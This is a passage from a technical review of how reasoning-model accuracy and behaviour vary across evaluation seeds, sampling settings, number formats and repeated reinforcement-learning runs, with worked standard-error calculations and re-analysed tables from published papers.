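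Yu and colleagues were also able to raise both measures, either by fine-tuning on a few good reasoning traces before reinforcement learning or by adding CIR and sufficiency to the reward. The second method matched the accuracy of ordinary training. When the reward was only for correct answers, whether the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the starting model.

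## Accuracy gains re-measured across evaluation seeds and settings

Many of the accuracy gains discussed so far come from contests with only 30 problems, where luck can change a score substantially. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025) measured the size of this effect by sampling new answers from finished models. It did not retrain any models, so its error bars leave out differences between training runs. It also counted right answers rather than checks or backtracks. Accuracy is still relevant because teams usually cite higher accuracy as evidence that a new behavior helps, and some reported jumps during training are jumps in accuracy.

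### Twenty seeds and thirty problems

The team tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from an easier contest) and MATH-500, using 20 evaluation seeds for each model. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points (1/30 of the score), so four or five problems can account for the 15-point difference.

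The paper describes these figures as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper end is too high for that. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, one pass over Q problems has a standard deviation of

(1/Q) √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The standard deviation is largest when every pᵢ is 0.5, which gives 9.1 points for 30 problems. The 15 points are presumably the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds. Robert and Qader (2026) cite the figure that way in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a related training method.

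Problems that a model always or never solves add nothing to the sum, so the real standard deviation is usually lower. It was 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two equally able checkpoints evaluated once each would differ by 7 points or more about one time in three. A jump of that size in a training curve could easily be luck, but R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME 2024 is too large for luck to explain.

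The standard error of a model's mean accuracy over n seeds is the standard deviation across seeds divided by √n. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. If two models each have a standard deviation of 5.5 points and are run on ten seeds each, a difference of about 5 points between their means is twice its standard error. For a 3-point difference to reach the same threshold, each model would need about 27 seeds.

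*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) calls an average of 16 answers per AIME problem unreliable for ranking models. It recommends at least 64 and reports averages of 128. It estimates the variance of the average score as p(1 − p)/(Qk), where p is the average accuracy, Q is the number of problems and k is the number of answers per problem. This formula somewhat overstates the noise because it treats all problems as equally hard. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured the noise directly by splitting one model's 128 answers per problem into 16 sets of eight. The average score on AIME 2024 was 27.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between sets, compared with the 2.9 points the formula predicts.

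Larger models' scores also vary between runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. Their plot shows scores from 30 to 70 percent for a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and from 70 to 100 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The curves are smoothed, which probably widens these ranges. Given the DeepSeek model's listed standard deviation of 5.8 points, its 50 runs should span about 26 points, not 40.

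Abdin and colleagues also warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points. For the DeepSeek model, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5 points about one time in six, but a 10-point gap less than one time in a hundred.

### Settings that move the score

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied the test conditions.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
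| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five in all | Up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software, two programs | 0 points for one model and 4.5 for another, on AIME 2024 |
| Maximum answer length | Lower limits reduced accuracy |
| Prompt format | Best with a mathematics instruction in the model's own chat template, worst with no template |

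Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making it less stable. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between seeds.

The team recommends finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and keeping them fixed across tests. This avoids handicapping a model with unsuitable settings, but it inflates the score if researchers choose the settings on the test itself. If eleven temperatures are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 1.7 points, the highest of the eleven will exceed the true score by about 2.7 points on average. A comparison is therefore fair only if both models get the same amount of tuning.

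Choosing the best checkpoint has the same effect. In an example from Robert and Qader, a model's best checkpoint scored 43.9 percent on AIME 2025, while its final checkpoint scored 41.1 percent.

Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The team describes the effect of the software as generally 1 to 2 points, but its figures for one of the two models differ by 4.5 points (22.2 and 17.7 percent). Each figure is an average over only three seeds, so the gap is less than twice its standard error. The hardware result has the same problem to a lesser degree. If each cluster's score is an average over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, five identical clusters would still differ by about 4.4 points from highest to lowest. The reported 8-point difference suggests that hardware matters, but chance could account for part of it.

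A tight length limit lowers accuracy because a model that runs out of tokens never gives its answer. Truncated answers or faulty grading are also much more likely than any weakness of DeepSeek-R1 to explain its low accuracy on MATH-500 in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's test. Even the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9 percent on the same problems when allowed 32,768 tokens.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

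Some teams try to avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to 0. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that this does not make scores repeatable (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). They ran four models this way on twelve configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

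| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

*Standard deviation of AIME 2024 accuracy across twelve configurations, in points, from Yuan and colleagues. Values that differ from zero only by rounding appear as 0.*

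The three columns are number formats. BF16, the usual choice, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. With as few digits as BF16 keeps, a change in the order of additions can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one configuration, while on another "have" was ahead with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent.

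On MATH-500, more than 90 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The reasoning models are affected more because their answers are much longer and the top candidates for the next token are often nearly tied.

For that model, greedy decoding in BF16 was no more stable than random sampling, for which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points across evaluation seeds. A single greedy run on AIME is therefore best treated as one random draw, even though repeating it on the same machine may give the same result. Answer lengths also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem, so comparing lengths from one greedy run is just as unreliable.

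Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding adds a further source of variance when the temperature is above zero, but their evidence for this is weaker. In BF16, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score varied between configurations by 1.7 points with 16 sampled runs and by 0.4 points with 64. Sampling alone, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run, would produce variation of about 1.6 and 0.8 points. With 64 runs, scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16. Rounding seems to act mostly like a change of seed here, and averaging more runs reduces both kinds of noise.

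Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that each user's answer depends on how busy the server is, because the batch size varies with load. It corrects a common explanation, quoted from Yuan's paper, that results vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time.

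One remedy is to write the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built in such routines. Yuan's team proposes storing the weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32, which uses 34 percent less memory than FP32 throughout.

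Both remedies make it easier to find errors and to repeat an experiment exactly, but they don't make the result more representative, because a repeatable run is still only one of the possible runs.

### Published models measured again

With these problems in mind, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that other teams had released, using one software setup, one type of processor and settings tuned for each model. AIME and AMC scores are averages over ten seeds. Several models had started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and then gone through reinforcement learning. One of them, Open-RS2, scored 31.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 7.7, and its starting model scored 28.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The standard error of the difference is

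√(7.7²/10 + 4.8²/10) ≈ 2.9 points

The 2.6-point difference is smaller than that, so the test is not good evidence that Open-RS2 is better. DeepScaleR scored 37.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6. Its 8.3-point advantage is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance in sampling would rarely produce.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Gain on AIME 2024 | In standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | In standard errors |
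|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

*Gains in points over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, calculated from the means and standard deviations in Hochlehnert and colleagues.*

The team concludes that only DeepScaleR improved robustly and that most of the other gains were not meaningful. The figures are slightly more favorable than that. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 and STILL-3's on AIME 2024 are each more than twice their standard error, though among this many comparisons one or two could reach that level by chance.

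Too few samples can't be the whole reason published gains disappeared. The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, averaging over 32 answers per problem, which is more than Hochlehnert's team used. With that many answers, sampling noise would be about one point, so a difference in settings, software or the starting model's score is a better explanation.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, scores between 42.9 and 47.5 percent on AIME 2024, depending on the seed, which is higher than any model in the table. But AIME still has 30 problems a year, so the same error bars apply to mid-range scores today.

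#### The choice of problems

The standard errors above measure only how much scores would vary if the same models attempted the same 30 problems again. A different 30 problems would also change the scores. If the AIME 2024 problems are like a random selection from many similar ones, the published mean and standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B imply that the choice of problems adds a standard error of about 6.7 points to its score, which more seeds would not reduce.

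When two models attempt the same problems, only part of the error cancels, because training can help with some types of problem and not others. DeepScaleR's gain is credible largely because it was nearly the same on two separate sets of 30 problems.

A benchmark that generates its own problems can measure this noise, but contest problems are harder to produce in large numbers. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, drew 20 new sets of easy problems and tested eight models on each. For five of the eight models, the standard deviation was below 4 percent of the mean. This is more informative than the finding that differences between models and conditions accounted for about 95 percent of the variance in scores, because that share would also be high if the models merely differed greatly in ability.

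### The gains from zero RL

The results were better for models trained directly from base models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 29.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Oat-Zero, from Liu's team | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 43.8 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 41.3 |
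| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 30.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 | 39.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 47.6 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 38.7 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Hochlehnert and colleagues.*

On MATH-500, zero RL added between 12 and 20 points to these two base models, many times the sampling error. One of them was SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-7B, in which Zeng's judge had detected little change in reflective behaviors during training. A team outside the project has now confirmed that this model's accuracy rose, so its improvement with little change in those behaviors can't be dismissed as a lucky evaluation.

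SimpleRL-Zoo's 2-point gain on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unclear, however, because it is only about one standard error. A few MATH-500 results are also suspiciously unstable. On 500 problems, independent sampling should give a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, but the team reports 6.5 for SimpleRL-Zoo's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Something other than sampling probably differed between that model's three runs.

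Open-Reasoner-Zero did best among the models trained with reinforcement learning from a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned version by large margins on all benchmarks, but their table has one exception. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, it scored 31.6 percent and the instruction-tuned version scored 34.9. On AIME 2025, it scored more than twice as high as the instruction-tuned version.

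The other zero-RL models gained little on AIME 2025, which the team attributes to overfitting. That may be part of the reason, but even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, perhaps because its pretraining data contained some of the 2024 problems.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, raised scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 by similar amounts. OpenThinker, which started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, gained 18 and 19 points, respectively.

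In the Phi-4-reasoning report, reinforcement learning added substantially to accuracy after such fine-tuning. Microsoft fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on traces from o3-mini, then trained it for 90 steps with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 63.1 to 78.0 percent. With 50 runs of each model, the standard error of that difference is only about 1.1 points. Abdin and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, so the 7-point gain there may be inflated, but the choice gave no direct advantage on AIME 2025. The weak results for most of the 1.5-billion-parameter models may therefore reflect those models and recipes more than reinforcement learning after distillation in general.

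### Long answers and lost diversity

Hochlehnert and colleagues also checked two claims about how reasoning models behave. The first, that wrong answers tend to be longer, held up. Across six benchmarks, accuracy fell steadily as answers got longer, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The pattern appeared both in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models trained by fine-tuning, and it remained among answers that ended well before the token limit.

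This agrees with Liu's measurements of R1-Zero but does not show that writing more causes mistakes, because the histograms combine easy and hard problems.

The second claim was that training for reasoning makes a model's answers less diverse. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training makes the model repeat one approach, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find this pattern consistently. They write that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too, but their table includes three exceptions: DeepScaleR on AMC 2023, and II-Thought and Open-RS3 on AIME 2024.

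| Model and test | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@5 | Change in pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| Open-RS3, AIME 2024 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

*Points relative to the starting model, from Hochlehnert and colleagues.*

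The declines are small enough to be noise. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, pass@8 varied between sets of eight answers with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, much more than pass@1. With this much noise, we also can't rule out a real loss of diversity from the table. DeepScaleR's results on AIME 2024 suggest the milder possibility that training mostly made it more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve within ten attempts.

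Robert and Qader later described reduced diversity as the main failure in on-policy self-distillation, where a copy of the model that has seen the solution scores the model's own attempts token by token.

### Ten seeds in the papers of 2026

Ten evaluation seeds amount to ten sampled answers per problem, so a paper can follow the advice by averaging at least ten answers per problem, even if it doesn't report multiple seeds. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), for instance, averages 32 answers per AIME problem, which makes the result more precise. It also fixes its seed at 42, so the result is easier to repeat.

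There seems to be no systematic count of how many papers now meet the standard, and practice varies across four papers from 2026. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* tests the same checkpoints under three seeds with eight answers per problem each, or 24 in total. *HintMR* uses eight seeds, just short of ten, but reports standard errors for its AIME scores. *The Tell-Tale Norm* also repeats each evaluation eight times, but omits the standard deviations from its tables for lack of space and gives only an upper limit of 5 points for AIME. *Focal Reward* averages its main results over several evaluation runs and includes error bars for most experiments.

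At the other extreme, *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) reports no error bars, saying they are rare in RLVR studies because of the computation required. That is a good reason not to repeat a long training run, but it doesn't explain why evaluation results lack error bars. Evaluating a model ten times on 30 problems takes 300 answers, while Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 8,192 in a single training step.

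Repeated training runs are even rarer. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a single training run per configuration as common practice and uses one for each configuration in its main results.

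## The same training run repeated with new seeds

Teams that repeat a training run with new seeds usually report accuracy for three runs in an appendix. Only a few report any measure of behavior.

### Accuracy from run to run

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, applied zero RL to Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. They mainly studied critics, the second networks that PPO uses to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to end up right. To check their baselines, they ran GRPO and VC-PPO, a variant of PPO, three times each.

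| Run | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, first seed | 26.5 | 22.9 | 87.2 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, second seed | 24.2 | 22.7 | 87.7 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, third seed | 24.6 | 21.3 | 87.1 | 49.5 |
| VC-PPO, first seed | 25.8 | 21.7 | 87.5 | 50.4 |
| VC-PPO, second seed | 27.5 | 22.7 | 87.9 | 51.2 |
| VC-PPO, third seed | 25.2 | 21.5 | 88.5 | 50.9 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Shan and colleagues.*

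The three GRPO averages lie within about 0.7 points of each other, and even that small spread may come entirely from sampling noise. The team sampled 16 answers per problem, so sampling alone could give the AIME 2024 scores a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points, and the observed standard deviation across the three GRPO runs is 1.2. For the six-benchmark average, sampling noise from the three smallest contests could contribute a standard deviation of up to 0.55 points, and the observed value is 0.40. With this base model and recipe, any effect of a new seed on accuracy was too small to detect with these tests.

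Differences of one point between methods are still doubtful. Shan and colleagues describe their own method, GenAC, as clearly distinguished from both baselines, but they trained it only once. It averaged 51.9 percent, about 1.05 points above the VC-PPO mean. If VC-PPO runs vary as much as these three did, a fourth would land at least that far from the mean about one time in six.

The same paper also contains a sign that steady accuracy can hide unsteady parts. The team trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten seeds each. For the standard kind, which outputs a single number, the final error varied sharply between seeds at every size. VC-PPO relies on that kind of critic, yet its three runs finished within 0.84 points of each other. (The runs may have shared one pretrained critic, in which case the comparison is less telling.)

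### Answer length

In *QLPO*'s repeated GRPO runs, answer length varied far more between seeds than accuracy did. The standard deviation of length was about 12 percent of the mean for both the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

Measuring the spread between seeds against the change that training produced is a better way to compare length with accuracy than using percentages of the mean. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 65.4 to 68.7 percent, a gain of 6.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. It raised the average length from about 7,950 to 9,260 tokens, an increase of only 1.2 times the standard deviation. A team that trained this model once could be confident of the accuracy gain, but it couldn't tell from the average length whether the recipe makes answers longer.

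The main results make it even less likely that answers lengthened in general. The whole increase in average length came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where answers grew from about 11,300 to 19,300 tokens. Average length fell slightly over the four mathematics benchmarks. The means over three seeds match the averages of these main results to the last digit, so the main results are presumably seed averages too, although the paper does not state this.

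Some effects on answer length are large enough to distinguish from seed noise with three seeds per method. *QLPO* proposes training preferentially on short correct and long incorrect answers. Compared with GRPO, this method shortened the two models' answers by about 2,500 and 1,000 tokens, or 3.2 and 5.8 times the standard errors of the differences.

### An effect that changed sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) repeated training to find out whether a model's decisions depend on the reasoning it writes. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation, reasons about it, and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. The model had learned to write out its reasoning before this training, so this is not zero RL.

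They measured dependence in three steps:

1. The model reasons in full and decides.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off halfway and have the model decide again. In the untrained model, this changed 27.7 percent of decisions.
3. They replace the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and have it decide once more. This changed 40.3 percent.

The dependence gap is the second percentage minus the first, or +0.126 as a proportion. A positive gap means that the model stays closer to its original decision when given half of its own reasoning than when given meaningless filler. The filler is an important control because interrupting the reasoning disturbs this model whatever the content. Without any reasoning, it speaks at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should stay silent.

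The pair then trained the model with GRPO under two rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus if finishing the reasoning led to a different decision than stopping partway.

| Reward | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | 95 percent interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | −0.20 to +0.26 |
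| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | +0.03 to +0.14 |

*Dependence gaps from Mendi and Bent. The means and intervals are calculated from them.*

The intervals are the mean ± 4.30 × s/√3, where s is the standard deviation across the three runs. The factor is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of s.

With the reward for correct decisions, the gap was positive in two runs and negative in the one with the second seed, where filler disturbed fewer decisions than the first half of the model's real reasoning did. Each result was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02 or less, but the tests compare decisions within one trained model, so they show that the gap is real for that model. A researcher who ran only the third seed would have had strong evidence that decisions depend on the reasoning, and would have had strong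 evidence against it after running only the second. Mendi and Bent conclude that anyone comparing rewards should count training runs, not test questions, as the independent observations.

The mean is close to zero, so a standard deviation of 0.09 is enough to make the sign differ between runs. The three results with the bonus are closer together, but this doesn't show that the bonus made training more consistent. With three runs each, chance alone would produce a difference in spread this large about one time in eight. The two means differ by about one standard error.

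All six trained models had a smaller gap than the untrained model's +0.126, so reinforcement learning may have somewhat weakened the link between reasoning and decision. But all six comparisons use the same single measurement of the untrained model, so any error in it affects them all.

Part of the variation probably arose because the model learned from so few groups of answers. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight answers earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. With 16 conversations per step, each update depended on roughly one group, and the whole 150-step run on perhaps 150. If more groups had contained differing rewards, more of the random variation would have averaged out.

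It is also unclear whether the three runs made equally good decisions. Mendi and Bent write that the differences in decision quality between their policies fall within the variation between runs, but they list results by seed only for the dependence gap.

### A habit that stayed the same while accuracy moved

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows the reverse pattern. It taught models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The repeated stage was supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is about seeds in general, not RLVR.

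| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 68.7% | 76.4% |
| Logic score | 56.2% | 35.6% | 54.0% |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*From *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.*

Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across seeds, more than any effect of data or recipe that the team had measured in single runs, while the language of the reasoning never changed. But this habit had two advantages over one that has to emerge from a reward for correct answers. The configuration's training examples all contained Greek reasoning, so every update taught the habit directly, and the share of Greek reasoning was at its maximum, so it could not vary upward.

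In the same runs, the share of answers without the requested final line varied more than any other figure, from 3 to 41 percent. The run with the highest share also had the lowest accuracy, so much of the apparent loss in ability may be a failure to follow the answer format. The logic questions have three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". With a new seed, one model recognized only 17.3 percent of true statements, down from 84.7 percent, because it answered "unknown" more often. The other two classes were not affected.

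The study presents reasoning length as better evidence that behavior is stable, because length has no maximum. The reasoning in the three runs was 132, 148 and 152 words long. The spread is 7 percent of the mean, slightly larger than the 6 percent for accuracy. The lengths look stable only when compared with the effect of fine-tuning, which shortened the reasoning from about 1,010 words.

That comparison, between the effect of training and the spread between seeds, can be made for several of these results.

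| Quantity | Before training | After training, mean of three seeds | Change, in standard deviations between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 65.4% | 68.7% | 6.5 |
| Answer length, same runs | 7,952 tokens | 9,256 tokens | 1.2 |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 37.3% | 43.0% | 8 |
| Answer length, same runs | 2,466 tokens | 2,095 tokens | 1.5 |
| Dependence gap, Qwen3-8B, GRPO for correct decisions | 0.126 | 0.029 | 1.1 |
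| Accuracy, Greek fine-tuning | 77.2% | 73.8% | 0.8 |
| Length of reasoning, same runs | 1,010 words | 144 words | about 80 |

Calculated from *QLPO*, Mendi and Bent and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

The figures in the last column are rough, because with only three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The differences between rows are still informative. In the two GRPO studies, accuracy is the only quantity that training changed by much more than a new seed would. In the Greek study, the behavior that the examples demonstrated changed most reliably.

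The model still wrote 98.2 percent of its reasoning traces in Greek after further reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy. In the experiment by Kou and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning removed the "Wait," that fine-tuning had introduced. Whether a taught habit lasts evidently depends on the habit and on how the model is trained.

### Why equal accuracy leaves room for different behavior

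Rewarding correct answers pushes every run toward higher accuracy, but it neither encourages nor discourages habits that don't affect correctness. Suppose that re-checking neither helps nor hurts on a set of problems, and that each update moves the log-odds of re-checking by 0.02, up or down at random. After 400 updates, a typical run will have drifted by 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. If re-checking began in 50 percent of answers, many runs would end near 40 or 60 percent, with the same accuracy. Real habits are seldom completely neutral, and clipping can favor those that are already common, but the example shows how behavior can vary more between runs than accuracy does. When the reward carries no information, it doesn't push the runs toward higher accuracy either. This fits the runs by Shao and colleagues with random rewards and no clipping, in which accuracy varied greatly between seeds.

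Differences between runs also depend on what the seed controls. In the Greek study, it set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples, but the training texts were the same each time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training texts, so two runs can differ from the first step even if they use the same problems in the same order. Shan and colleagues, *QLPO*, and Mendi and Bent do not specify what their seeds controlled. Their spreads may include different sources of chance, which is another reason not to compare them too closely.

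A behavior that the reward acts on should be more repeatable, and an experiment with programming problems supports this. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs under rewards of varying strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only tests with small inputs, which a slow brute-force solution can do, while the strictest required it to pass every test. The share of hard problems solved was nearly the same across rewards, but on those problems models trained with loose rewards more often exceeded the time or memory limit, and those trained with strict rewards more often gave wrong results or crashed. The paper reports that this trade-off persists across random seeds in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

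Those models reached similar scores but failed in different ways, and the failures varied with the reward rather than the seed. If that holds more widely, a habit should recur when the reward or the training examples consistently favor it. DeepSeek's claim about self-verification is harder to judge because the reward favors checking only as far as it produces more right answers, which varies with the model and the task.

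Models with equal scores can also solve different problems. Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of a loosely and a strictly trained model in varying proportions, including proportions beyond either original. The share of problems solved hardly changed over a wide range of mixtures. Across the full range, though, 47.2 percent of the hard problems were solvable with some mixtures and not others. Neighboring mixtures shared more than 80 percent of their solved problems, while those at opposite extremes shared about 55 percent. Sampling luck explains some of these differences, but it should reduce the overlap about equally for neighboring and distant mixtures.

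A simple measure would reveal the same thing for two training seeds. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use it to compare a model's answers to two wordings of the same question. Let R be the share of questions answered correctly both times and U the share answered correctly exactly once. Then

average accuracy = R + U/2

so the same average can come from a large R and a small U, or the reverse. In their test, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 percent with one wording and 72.0 percent with the other, yet on 32.9 percent of the questions with two readable answers, only one of the two was right. For two training runs, a large U would mean that they had learned to solve different problems, provided that the researchers sampled enough answers to rule out luck at test time.

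### Checks and backtracks across seeds

None of the studies in this section report how often the model verified or backtracked under each seed. The closest evidence comes from Kou and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B twice, changing only the training seed. At the end of both runs, the model's outputs never contained the word "wait". Two runs can't rule out that other seeds would produce the word, and a model can check its work without using it.

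How many runs such a count would need depends on the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a standard formula for comparing two recipes:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, Δ is the true difference between the recipes, and n is the number of runs per recipe needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the Greek study, σ for accuracy was 4.4 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both beyond the team's budget.

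None of the studies considered here reports the standard deviation of verification between seeds, so any calculation has to assume one. If the standard deviation in the share of answers containing a check were 10 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two recipes would take about 21 runs of each. An increase as large as the one Zeng and colleagues found in Mistral-Small-24B, from almost none to about half of all answers, would be clear after a few runs. The smaller increases in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B could look quite different with another seed.

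The compute needed to repeat a run depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of its answers. Each of Mendi and Bent's runs took two to three hours. Detecting a difference as large as the one between their two average gaps would take about 30 runs per reward, or 120 to 180 hours of training in total. That is a lot for a small group, but far less than the roughly 101,000 GPU hours DeepSeek used for its single run.

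## What a claim about an instilled disposition has to show

The sentence "RL taught the model to check its work" contains four claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Error without the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model checks more often than before training | Base model and trained model on the same problems, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit | Crediting training with a habit the base model had, or with the effect of longer answers |
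| The passages really are checks | Half-finished solutions with and without a planted error | Counting a verbal habit as checking |
| The reward for correct answers caused the increase | Runs that reward answers at random or only for their format, with all other settings equal | Crediting correctness with the effects of clipping or formatting |
| The recipe produces the increase reliably | Several runs that differ only in the training seed | Taking a property of one model for a property of the method |

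Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. In Kou's RL-Zero run on OLMo-3, "wait" became both more frequent and more closely tied to planted errors, which supports the first two claims for that model. But this was a single run with no random-reward control, so it does not settle the other two.

The claim that the reward caused the behavior also needs several seeds for each reward. If the rate of checking has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, even when the reward makes no difference.

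*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tests the cause carefully, using predictions written down before reinforcement learning began and a comparison with random rewards. Training reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24 to 2.5 percent, while random rewards left it flat. The researchers also predicted that the model would more often obey an instruction to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as short of the threshold they had set. Because the share of answers without the final line had varied widely between fine-tuning seeds, only repeated runs can show how reliably training reduces it.

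### Where the variation in a measured rate comes from

Suppose researchers measure the share of answers that contain a check. They use R training runs, give every run the same P problems, and sample S answers per problem. The variance of their average is approximately

σ²_run / R + σ²_problem / P + σ²_answer / (R × P × S)

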